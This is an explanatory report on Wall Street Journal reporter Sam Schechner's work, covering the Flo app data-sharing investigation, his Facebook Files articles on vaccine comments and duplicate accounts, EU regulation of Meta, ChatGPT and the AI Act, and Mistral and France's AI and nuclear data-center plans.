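# Sam Schechner's Wall Street Journal reporting on AI labs and European AI policy

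## Who Sam Schechner is and how he reported on Facebook

Sam Schechner is a technology reporter in the Paris bureau of *The Wall Street Journal*. He covers the European Union's efforts to regulate large technology companies, the French AI company Mistral, the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, and the harm chatbots can do to users. Before he covered AI, he spent years reporting on how TikTok, Instagram and other apps can hurt people, particularly teenagers, according to *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, an Online Journalism Awards entry about his later work on chatbots.

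The Journal's news and opinion sections have separate staffs and editors. Its editorials have favored free markets and light regulation for decades, but they don't commit any reporter to that view, so an editorial against a European fine is no evidence of what Schechner thinks of the fine. His own articles seldom reveal his opinion either, since the paper's news reporters don't argue a position in print. That leaves only indirect evidence from which subjects he picks, whom he calls, and what he tests, though editors and co-authors share in those choices. There are small exceptions. He heads his social-media profile with the line "All copy human-generated", and in May 2025 he talked about feeling dumber from relying on AI in a radio segment listed on WNYC's *Sam Schechner* page.

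### Testing what phone apps send to Facebook

*You Give Apps Sensitive Personal Information. Then They Tell Facebook* (Schechner and Secada, February 22, 2019) reported that popular phone apps were sending intimate data to Facebook seconds after users entered it. A test of Flo, a period tracker, helped prompt the investigation. Schechner entered made-up dates and saw the app immediately notify Facebook of the change, as he recounted days later in WKNO FM's *Apps Give Private Data To Facebook Without User's Knowledge or Permission* (2019). When he switched the app to pregnancy mode, it showed confetti on the screen and notified Facebook of the switch too.

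The Journal then tested more than 70 of the most popular apps in Apple's store, all in categories that handle sensitive information. Monitoring software recorded the internet traffic from each app while it was in use, including data sent to Facebook or other outside companies. At least 11 apps sent Facebook potentially sensitive information, either data users had typed in or records of what they had done.

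The data traveled through a software-development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that one company supplies and another builds into its app. Facebook's SDK lets developers log what people do in an app, study the totals and later aim Facebook ads at the same people. It logs standard actions, such as completing a purchase, but developers can also define "custom app events", and apps sent the sensitive information through these. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, later filed a complaint against Flo's maker, *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc*, which cites an event titled "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". That title alone revealed that the user was pregnant. The SDK sent such events whether or not the user had a Facebook account, and Flo's included a unique advertising identifier, which a company can match to a device or a profile.

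Flo's maker claimed 25 million active users. Instant Heart Rate, the leading heart-rate app on iPhones, sent Facebook each reading immediately after taking it. Schechner and Secada also named Realtor.com, a house-hunting app that sent Facebook the listings users viewed and marked as favorites. Its owner is a subsidiary of News Corp, which also owns the Journal. At least six of the top 15 health and fitness apps in the US store sent something sensitive, but none of the top ten finance apps appeared to. Because the reporters deliberately looked in sensitive categories, their count of 11 out of 70 doesn't estimate the rate for apps in general, and they don't present it that way.

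Schechner told a radio interviewer that he was a tech reporter, not a software engineer. The Journal had specialists check the work. It commissioned Disconnect, which makes privacy software, to retest some of the apps, and Disconnect confirmed the findings. The Journal's own tool couldn't decipher traffic from Android phones, so Esther Onfroy, the co-founder of a cybersecurity firm, ran a separate test on Android. She found that at least one of the flagged apps, the weight-loss app BetterMe, was sharing users' weights and heights there too.

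Flo first said that it sent no "critical user data" and that the data Facebook received was "depersonalized". The recorded traffic included an advertising identifier, which made that hard to maintain. Flo then promised to "substantially limit" its use of outside analytics. Facebook blamed the developers, whose contracts forbade them to send health information, and called data sharing through SDKs "industry standard practice". It also said it didn't use custom events to personalize ads or content, although its terms allowed it to.

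The Journal couldn't test that last statement, because traffic monitoring shows what data leaves the phone but not what happens to it on Facebook's servers. Legal proceedings later addressed how Facebook used such data. The FTC alleged in 2021 that Facebook had used Flo's event data for its own purposes, including research and development, without knowing that the data contained health information. In a users' lawsuit, the judge wrote in the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the evidence before him included how Facebook's parent used data from the SDK for its advertising business and machine learning.

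Hours after publication, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, ordered two state agencies to investigate, according to Fox Business' *NY to probe Facebook over report on personal data access*. The Journal ran its tests again that Sunday, and Schechner (2019) reported in *Popular apps cease sharing data with Facebook* that at least four apps, including Flo and Instant Heart Rate, had stopped sending the data. Facebook also reminded large developers of its ban on sensitive information.

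The New York inquiry took two years. *Facebook taking steps to stop collecting sensitive data from apps* (Thorbecke, 2021) reported that the inquiry found Facebook had done little to enforce that ban but had since improved. The state's financial regulator was an odd agency for the job, because the only part of Facebook it licenses is a payments subsidiary. Hinshaw's client alert, *New York DFS Issues Report Detailing Findings From Its Investigation of Facebook* (2021), noted that this subsidiary had no involvement in the matter.

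The FTC brought a complaint against Flo instead. According to the complaint, Flo began sending health information to Facebook in June 2016 and stopped because of the Journal's story, the day after it was published. More than 300 users wrote in to complain. The final settlement required Flo to get users' consent before sharing health data, submit to an independent privacy review and instruct the companies that had received the data to destroy it. The complaint also lists Google and the analytics firms AppsFlyer and Flurry as recipients of Flo's custom events, while the Journal's headline named only Facebook.

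In August 2025 a California jury in the users' lawsuit unanimously found that Meta, as Facebook's parent company has been named since October 2021, had broken the state's privacy law by eavesdropping on or recording what women entered into Flo. Before trial, the defendants had argued that the users' time to sue began running when Schechner's article was published, but Meta dropped that argument at trial. Google, Flo and Flurry had settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page kept by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that the judge said in October 2026 he would approve the deal. The judge also signaled support for a plan under which Meta might owe billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge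 Backs Users* (2025).

### The Facebook Files

Two years after the app story, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents to the Journal and only later, as Nieman Lab noted, to other news organizations. Horwitz, Wells and colleagues (2021) drew on research reports, employees' online discussions and drafts of presentations to senior management for *The Facebook Files*, a series that began on September 13, 2021. They concluded that Facebook knew in detail how its platforms caused harm and had repeatedly failed to fix them.

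Hendrix (2021), in *The Facebook Papers*, lists 13 Journal pieces up to October 25, 2021. Jeff Horwitz has a byline on 11 of them and Schechner on two, one about vaccine misinformation and the other about duplicate accounts. Georgia Wells, Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman wrote the best-known article, on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The Online Journalism Awards' *The Facebook Files* entry credits the series with leading to congressional hearings and to Facebook's decision to pause a version of Instagram for children. That credit belongs to a large team, as does the credit for "Musk Above the Law", the Journal's series on Elon Musk, which won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting. Schechner described his part in the Musk series as "a small role".

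Schechner's first Facebook Files article, *How Facebook Hobbled Mark Zuckerberg's Bid to Get America Vaccinated*, written with Horwitz and Glazer, appeared on September 17, 2021. In mid-March of that year, Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had announced that the company would help push 50 million people toward Covid-19 vaccines. The article reported that for more than a month, Facebook's own researchers warned that comments were undermining the effort, often beneath posts from health authorities that Facebook wanted people to see.

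According to internal memos, initial testing found that roughly 41% of comments on English-language vaccine posts risked discouraging vaccination, and users were seeing comments on vaccine posts 775 million times a day. Another researcher took a random sample of English-language comments that mentioned Covid and vaccines, read 110 of them and judged about two-thirds to be "anti-vax". In his memo, he compared this with a poll in which the share of Americans with such views was 40 percentage points lower. He worried that readers would mistake the comments for public opinion.

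Facebook had built its detection systems for posts, and they didn't work on comments. By late February two data scientists had improvised a rough scan, and one of them called the company's ability to detect comments discouraging vaccination "bad in English, and basically non-existent elsewhere". The systems also missed some posts, including one that called vaccines experimental and reached three million views because the software misidentified its language as Romanian. In the groups that Facebook had shut down for Covid misinformation, 5% of nearly 150,000 posters had produced half of all posts. The company eventually cut the number of comments a person could make on posts from health authorities from 300 an hour to 13, and in May it began to demote content that discouraged vaccination even indirectly.

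Facebook spokesman Aaron Simpson told Schechner and his co-authors that the research was preliminary and overstated the amount of misleading vaccine content. He objected to "narrowly characterizing leaked documents" that in his view showed a company working through a hard problem. He also said vaccine hesitancy among Americans on Facebook had fallen by about 50% since January.

This reply is partly right. One employee's reading of 110 comments is weak evidence, though a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine points, much smaller than the 40-point gap. The 41% isn't a measure of misinformation, because the comments ranged from personal objections to debunked falsehoods. But Simpson's figure doesn't refute the memos, because hesitancy could halve during a national vaccination campaign and still have fallen further without the comments. Nobody quoted in the article had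 measured how many people the comments put off, and Unicef, the UN children's agency, kept promoting its vaccine posts because its surveys showed that they were raising confidence. The word "hobbled" in the headline is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The documents do establish that Facebook's staff saw the problem early and that the company lacked the tools to deal with it.

The article's most quotable line also needs care, because it comes from one person and Facebook disputed the account. That person, who was familiar with a gathering of Facebook's leaders in September 2021, said the mood among some of them was "We created the machine and we can't control the machine". But the reporters themselves also describe a chief executive who sets a goal and can't steer his platform toward it, and they don't attribute that framing to a source.

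Schechner and Horwitz wrote the second article, *How Many Users Does Facebook Have*, published on October 21, 2021. It was about people with more than one account, which Facebook's rules forbid. An internal study of 5,000 recent sign-ups had found that at least 32% and as many as 56% belonged to existing users, figures repeated in MediaPost's *Duplicate Profiles Make Facebook's User Measurement Unreliable*. Advertisers use Facebook's estimates of their potential audience to decide what to spend. Facebook replied, in a statement that The Independent also carried, that nothing in the story changed the estimate of duplicates in its public filings. That is possible, because the study covered new accounts and the filings cover all accounts. But according to an internal presentation that spring, Facebook's system for detecting duplicates tended to undercount them, which leaves the public estimate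 in some doubt.

### Company statements against company knowledge

In each of these stories, the reporters checked a company's public statements against a record of what it did or knew. Flo's privacy policy promised not to share "information regarding your marked cycles", and the reporters checked that promise against the traffic leaving a phone. For the vaccine story, they compared what Facebook said publicly and internally about the same change. In late March 2021 the company let users turn off comments on their public posts, and its announcement didn't mention vaccines. Internally, Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, listed the change among policies "to combat vaccine discouragement".

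The app tests and the leaked memos have different weaknesses. Anyone with a phone and the right software could repeat the tests, as Disconnect did, but the tests couldn't show what happened to data after it reached Facebook's servers. The memos show what staff knew and when, but readers depend on the reporters' selection, so Simpson's complaint about narrow characterization deserves consideration even from someone who finds the memos damning. For his 2025 investigation of chatbot delusions, Schechner used a third kind of record, ChatGPT conversations that anyone could find online.

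## European regulation of technology companies, ChatGPT and AI

Facebook's use of personal data to sell advertising, the subject of the 2019 app story, also recurs in Schechner's coverage of European law. Four EU laws matter most in that coverage.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 to almost any organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU. A company may use such data only on one of six legal grounds, as noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, explains in its material on Meta. Consent is the best known. Meta has at different times relied on two others, the need to use the data to carry out its contract with the user and a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests don't outweigh. National data-protection authorities enforce the law, and the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters leads on cross-border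 cases. For Meta, that is the Irish authority. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal and harmful content. Platforms must explain their decisions to remove posts and file the explanations in a public database. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users, about a tenth of the population, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide revenue, while national regulators supervise most of the smaller ones.

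The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", the few companies that control access to services such as search, app stores and messaging. Its main requirements, according to CJR's *In Europe, a regulatory vise tightens around big tech* (2023), are that gatekeepers let rival services work with theirs, stop favoring their own products, and keep a user's data from different services separate unless the user agrees to combine it. The Commission enforces this law too, and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

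The AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposes only transparency requirements on some others. The European Commission's AI Office enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other AI systems.

### Meta's advertising in Europe

When the GDPR took effect, Meta began to treat personalized advertising as part of its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. After noyb complained, Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected the contract argument in January 2023. It fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to change its practices, according to Decision Marketing's *Meta ad opt-out branded ‘laughable and embarrassing’*.

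Schechner reported Meta's answer on March 30, six days before it took effect. Facebook and Instagram users in the EU would be able to object to Meta using their activity in its apps to choose ads. They would have to submit an online form, and Meta would review each request before honoring it. Users whose objections succeeded would still get ads targeted using broad categories of data, as IAPP's *Meta plans EU targeted advertising opt-outs* (2023) summarized the story.

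Meta introduced the form because it had changed its legal basis for using people's data from contract to legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object. Meta keeps using the data until someone finds the form and fills it in, whereas a consent screen would require it to get their agreement first. Critics called it "the form from hell". noyb described the change of legal basis as a "switch from one unlawful basis to the next" and published its own form, which its founder, Max Schrems, said would make Meta justify its interest instead of making users justify theirs.

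In May, Schechner covered a larger fine of €1.2 billion, the biggest yet under the GDPR, for Meta's transfers of European users' data to the United States. The EU's highest court had found that US law gave Europeans too little protection from government surveillance. The Irish regulator ordered Meta to stop the transfers within months. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that the ruling risked carving the internet "into national and regional silos". In July, before the deadline, the Commission approved a new data-transfer agreement with Washington that allowed Meta to continue, so users saw no change. The fine affected Meta's products less than the January one, which was a third of the size.

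That same month, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice left little room for either contract or legitimate interests as a legal ground for personalized ads. Norway's privacy regulator, which applies the GDPR although the country is outside the EU, then ordered Meta to stop showing such ads to Norwegians without consent. On August 1, Schechner reported exclusively that Meta was offering to ask EU users for consent before showing them highly personalized ads. Meta had avoided asking for that consent for five years.

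The court had written in passing that users who refuse consent should get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In October, Schechner covered the subscription Meta based on that clause, which offered Facebook and Instagram without ads for €9.99 a month on the web, or about €120 a year. Anyone who didn't subscribe had to accept tracking or leave. The notices went out in November. Meyer (2023), who received one, wrote *Meta’s European privacy choice may not satisfy regulators*, and regulators were indeed not satisfied.

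Regulators came to call the model "pay or consent". In April 2024 the board of European data-protection authorities advised that large platforms offering only those two choices would in most cases not obtain valid consent, because people who can't afford the fee or can't leave the network aren't choosing freely. Meta replied, fairly, that the court itself had mentioned a fee and that many European newspapers made readers the same offer. The comparison with newspapers is limited, though, because their readers can usually find the news elsewhere and Facebook's users can't move their friends to another network.

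The Commission also challenged the same model under the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to offer people who refuse consent a less personalized but equivalent service. In November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price and added a free version with "less personalized" ads (Chan, 2024, *Worried about creepy ads on Instagram and Facebook?*). The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the months before that change. In December 2025 it accepted Meta's undertaking to give EU users a clearer choice, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for ads with limited personalization. The Commission said it would then monitor how many people chose the second option. Meta introduced a free alternative to full tracking about seven years after noyb's first complaint, and only once competition law applied alongside privacy law.

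Schechner's four stories cover the middle of this history, when the outcome was still undecided. Their sequence suggests, though he does not say so, that Meta made roughly the smallest change that might satisfy the latest order, then made another when that one fell short.

### What the DSA and DMA were supposed to do

In August 2023, as the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, Schechner and Kim Mackrael wrote about the two new laws. They quoted Brian Wieser, a technology analyst and former investment banker, who called their arrival a "Glass-Steagall moment for big tech". He said tech platforms were going from "effectively no regulation to heavy regulation".

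The comparison is to Glass-Steagall, the 1933 US law that separated commercial banking from investment banking. It somewhat overstates what the EU laws do, because Glass-Steagall forced banks to split and neither the DSA nor the DMA requires any company to do so. The nearest equivalent is the DMA's rule on keeping data from different services apart, and Meta was already contesting how that rule would apply. The Journal reported that Meta was telling regulators the rule shouldn't apply between Messenger and Facebook because Messenger was an integral part of Facebook. The Commission disagreed and in September 2023 listed Messenger as a separate service.

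Companies also challenged the laws in court, some before the Commission had finished hiring staff to enforce them. *Regulating Big Tech in Europe*, published by the digital-rights network EDRi, described the regulatory structure in mid-2023 as "slowly" being set up. Amazon challenged its listing among the largest platforms under the DSA, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged its status as a gatekeeper under the DMA. The EU's General Court ruled against ByteDance in July 2024 and against Amazon in November 2025.

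Wieser's forecast looks right about the duties but too strong about the penalties. The Commission issued the first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Each was about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue, roughly one seventieth of the maximum. The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, more than two years after the law began to apply to large platforms. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to data. In January 2026 the Commission opened another case against X over sexualized images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok.

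Companies changed their products in Europe even though the fines were small. Apple had resisted outside app stores on the iPhone since 2008, and in March 2024 it began to allow them in the EU. TikTok and Meta gave European users a way to turn off feeds built on their personal data. The companies made these changes before any fine, which is what a law with a 10% ceiling on fines is meant to achieve. It is harder to say how many people benefited, since an app store that few people install does little for competition.

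The Journal also examined whether the changes would spread beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who popularized the phrase "the Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere, told the paper that Meta and Google would struggle to defend their American practices once they behaved differently in Europe. So far, the companies have mostly managed to do so. Apple didn't extend its European app-store rules to American iPhones, and Meta offers its free choice of less personalized ads only in Europe. Apple did adopt USB-C charging ports on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, but a different EU law required the port, and making two kinds of phone costs more than maintaining two versions of a settings menu.

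The 2023 forecasts' main omission was pressure from the US government. The day after the first DMA fines, The Nation (2025) suggested that Europe could lose its willingness to confront the companies because of Donald Trump's trade policy. His administration later treated the rules as discrimination against American business. In December 2025, weeks after the X fine, it barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States. The pressure did not stop the Commission from fining companies through 2025, though it may help explain why the fines were small.

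### ChatGPT, Italy and "Disclose Your Sources"

European regulators first acted against ChatGPT under the GDPR, because the AI Act was still a draft. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the Garante suspected OpenAI of processing personal data unlawfully, objected that nothing kept minors off ChatGPT, and cited a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

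The order, which news reports called a ban, restricted data processing, and OpenAI complied by blocking access in Italy. The regulator gave the company until the end of April to meet a list of demands. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters, and OpenAI contested the fine.

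In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio asked whether European regulators were coordinating, whether a block was effective and proportionate, and how to protect children. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so no single authority was in charge and any national regulator could act alone. The block got quick concessions, but they were mostly notices and forms. The more serious objection, that OpenAI may have had no legal ground for collecting personal data from the web to train its models, was still unresolved when the service came back.

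The Journal covered Italy's action, but Schechner's byline on that coverage is unconfirmed. His April 2023 article, "Europe to ChatGPT: Disclose Your Sources", covered an addition to the draft AI Act. The Journal had seen draft text that would require developers of generative AI, which produces text or images, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material they had used, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could be forced to show its sources*.

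The addition was very new. Reuters, in an account carried by ThePrint, traced it to April 17, when Dragos Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, proposed requiring companies to disclose any copyrighted material in their training data. Four people who had been in the meetings described the proposal to Reuters. On the same day, the two joined other members in an open letter that agreed with parts of a widely publicized warning about the dangers of AI, but the duty lawmakers wrote into the draft that month concerned copyright.

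The draft was about what developers had fed into the model, though the headline could be read to mean that ChatGPT must cite a source for each answer. The final law kept the draft's phrase and requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Lawmakers widened the duty from copyrighted material to all training content, which relieved developers of deciding what was under copyright. They also left the AI Office to define "sufficiently." In a template published in July 2025, the office asks large developers to name their main public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. It doesn't ask for a list of works. A newspaper can therefore learn that a developer scraped its site heavily, but a novelist usually can't learn whether a particular book was in the data.

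Rights holders had warned of this in March 2025, when a coalition of publishers, journalists, and film and music companies criticized a draft of the guidance for developers. They said it wouldn't ensure that AI companies respected either the AI Act or EU copyright law, Meyer reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* (2025). Developers replied that a detailed list would expose trade secrets. The template favors the developers, and the law has led to less disclosure than the April 2023 headline suggested.

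### The AI Act, from proposal to delay

The Commission had proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. According to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), the proposal would prohibit uses of AI that posed an unacceptable risk, set mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and impose light duties or none on other uses. It included almost nothing about models with no fixed use. Much of the early argument was about police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Proposed AI and biometrics restrictions by EU draw mixed, muted reaction* quoted Bradford, who saw the proposal as an attempt to regain competitiveness in AI without giving up human rights. The Journal also reported on the proposal, but Schechner's byline is again unconfirmed.

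ChatGPT complicated the AI Act's system of risk levels because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, so its developer can't know in advance which level applies. Parliament wanted to place duties on the model itself. France, Germany and Italy resisted in the autumn of 2023, and the French company Mistral was among those lobbying against strict rules. Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states reached a deal on the night of December 8, after almost six months of talks, according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023).

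Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish the training summary. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

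The computing threshold is easy to check but is only a rough measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with less computing. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which partly solves this problem.

The member states gave final approval on May 21, 2024, and the law entered into force on August 1. Its provisions were to apply in stages: the bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the rest, including those for many high-risk systems, on August 2, 2026. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on July 10, 2025 to show model developers how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused, saying it went beyond the law.

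RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) predicted that pressure from inside the EU and from the United States would force a delay or an amendment. In November, Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the Commission was drafting changes, which it proposed later that month. Besides the political reasons, the Commission had a practical one. The technical standards for meeting the high-risk rules were late, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply. Civil-society groups answered that the companies asking for more time were often the ones that had opposed the rules from the start.

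Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules to August 2, 2028, according to *EU lawmakers strike provisional deal to soften AI Act* (2026). Both institutions had to formally adopt the deal, or the original deadline of August 2, 2026 would have stood. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reported that the deal also weakened some provisions, after businesses and policymakers had argued that the law was making European companies less competitive.

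These postponements concern high-risk uses. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the law set August 2, 2026 as the date the AI Office could start fining developers who break them. The part of the law that Schechner wrote about in April 2023, which wasn't in the original proposal, took effect before most of the high-risk rules that the Commission had designed the law around.

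## Mistral, France's AI plans and the 2025 Paris summit

While Mistral was lobbying against strict AI Act rules in 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on social media that the EU's proposed two-tier system would discourage innovative newcomers, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune. In July 2025 he joined dozens of European executives in asking the Commission to pause the law for two years, though Mistral signed the code of practice that same month.

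Schechner has written three main stories about Mistral. In the first, from February 2024, chief executive Arthur Mensch promised cheap models. In the second, from June 2025, Mensch was promoting Mistral as a way to gain independence from the United States. By the third, in May 2026, the company's main problem was finding enough money.

### A promise to build cheaply

Schechner's profile, *The 9-Month-Old AI Startup Challenging Silicon Valley’s Giants*, appeared in February 2024 as Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Mensch, then 31, had left a Google unit in Paris to start the company with two friends from engineering school. They raised €105 million in their first round in June 2023, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised them. By the time of the profile, they had raised more than $500 million, and investors valued the company at just over $2 billion.

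Mensch told Schechner that building good AI didn't require enormous scale. He wanted Mistral to be "the most capital-efficient company" in the field, a phrase he used about the company's strategy. Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024) repeated the line. He said the company's new model, Mistral Large, had cost less than €20 million to train, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company's biggest models cost well over $50 million. A figure like Mensch's covers one training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the computers that later answer users' questions, which account for much of an AI company's spending.

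Schechner wrote in his own voice that Mistral was challenging the conventional wisdom that the winners in AI would be American giants. But that day's news partly undercut this view, because Microsoft was taking a small stake in Mistral and would sell its new model, Mistral Large, through its cloud service. Mistral had made its name with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but it kept Mistral Large closed. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had listened to Mistral as a European champion during the AI Act negotiations, only for it to sign with Microsoft.

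The promise of low costs lasted less than a year. In January 2025 Mensch said that Mistral's need for capital was "definitely not going down" (Rojas, 2025, *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*). His technical point was sounder than his business forecast, because the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model Schechner tested for dangerous answers in February 2025, had just trained a strong model with far less computing than its American rivals used. But efficient training doesn't save a company money for long if its competitors adopt the same methods and also buy more chips.

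### A gigawatt of nuclear power

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote France as a place to build data centers and announced €109 billion of investment, much of it private, according to Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*.

On the first morning of the summit, Schechner posted his exclusive, "France Taps Nuclear Power for New AI Training Cluster". France planned to dedicate a gigawatt of nuclear power, roughly the output of one of its smaller reactors, to a single AI-computing project, with the first 250 megawatts running by the end of 2026. insideHPC's *‘Plug, Baby, Plug’* (2025) quotes the Journal's comparison with Stargate, the American project backed by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which was starting with 200 megawatts in Texas and planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts. The title is Macron's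 answer to Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

Fluidstack, a London company that rents out computing for AI, would lead the project. It planned to install about 120,000 Nvidia chips at first and 500,000 by 2028, and it talked about reaching 10 gigawatts by 2030, according to a summary of the exclusive in MNI's *France Pledges 1GW Nuclear Power to AI Project*. France had the electricity for the project because its 57 reactors already produced more than the country used. Fluidstack still needed to raise the money and hoped to borrow €10 billion, partly against the value of the chips. Nvidia had assured it that the chips would be available.

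Schechner's story included the main reason for doubt, which was that Fluidstack had signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government, a statement of intent much weaker than a construction contract. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that week, investors and experts also warned that the wait for a grid connection could reduce France's nuclear advantage. Even a country with spare electricity can need years to build the lines that deliver a gigawatt to one site.

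In March 2026, Fluidstack dropped its project at Bosquel, the site in northern France that local authorities had chosen it to develop, and left a second project tied to Mistral south of Paris, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The grid operator had marked Bosquel for a faster power connection, so a slow grid connection can't fully explain the withdrawal. Fluidstack turned to the US, where it had meanwhile won a $50 billion agreement to build data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas.

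Two months later, SoftBank Group (2026) announced that its majority-owned joint venture with the French company Sesterce would build the one-gigawatt campus instead. SoftBank also backs Stargate, the project the campus was meant to rival. Bosquel is now part of a first phase of 3.1 gigawatts across three sites, due by 2031. Schechner reported the government's plan accurately, but France will miss the 2026 date by years.

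France secured more than €110 billion in new pledges for AI and data centers at an investment summit in 2026, though officials and investors again warned that the grid and permits could cause delays (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*). Another project from the time of the Paris summit, a €50 billion campus financed by the Emirati fund MGX, France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia, is still going ahead at Fouju, a village of 650 people. The regional environment authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", and some residents are worried, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*.

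### Vance's speech and the turn from safety

Governments met in Britain in November 2023 for the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, to discuss catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off". AP (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI, with Washington favoring a hands-off approach while Europe tightened its rules.

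Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech. In the institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, he called it a significant departure from earlier summits, whose tone he had found "pessimistic and foreboding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity and said governments needed to move faster on the risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

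The summit's hosts had already turned toward investment, so the shift wasn't Vance's doing alone. Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, both promised to overhaul regulation to speed up AI, while saying they would keep Europe's commitments on privacy and climate. "We must cut red tape, and we will," von der Leyen said. In the corridors, people talked about money. Nicolas Miailhe, whose Paris startup PRISM Eval tests AI models for weaknesses, told Walt that Europeans were good at research but lacked "the capitalistic firepower" of their rivals.

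The nuclear exclusive is the only summit article that is certainly Schechner's. His byline on the Journal's coverage of Vance's speech is unconfirmed. The parts of the exclusive that trade publications relayed covered power, chips and financing, and quoted no safety critics. TechRadar's *France set to pledge one gigawatt of nuclear power for AI* repeated an Nvidia executive's remark that "power is the number one consideration". That focus is reasonable for a story about electricity, and Schechner had covered safety testing at Anthropic only two months earlier. Still, a reader who knew the summit only from this scoop would have taken it for an investment fair, which is largely what Macron wanted it to be.

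### Selling independence from Washington

Since Mistral's founding, French politicians had talked about "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a country can use without depending on foreign companies. The Trump administration's combative approach to European tech rules made that talk more urgent, according to an interview with Mensch in Fortune (2025). By the time Schechner interviewed Mensch in June 2025, Mistral was benefiting from distrust of the United States. Mensch said that European customers were looking for alternatives and that revenue was on pace to pass $100 million a year.

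Mistral was also about to become a provider of computing power. It planned a 40-megawatt data center with 18,000 Nvidia chips, where customers could run AI without using an American cloud service. Macron was the company's most prominent promoter. In February he had told French television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. In June he joined Mensch and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage at a Paris trade fair and endorsed the chip deal as a gain for French sovereignty. His support helped Mistral with large French companies, which take note of what the president wants, but it didn't cover the cost of the chips.

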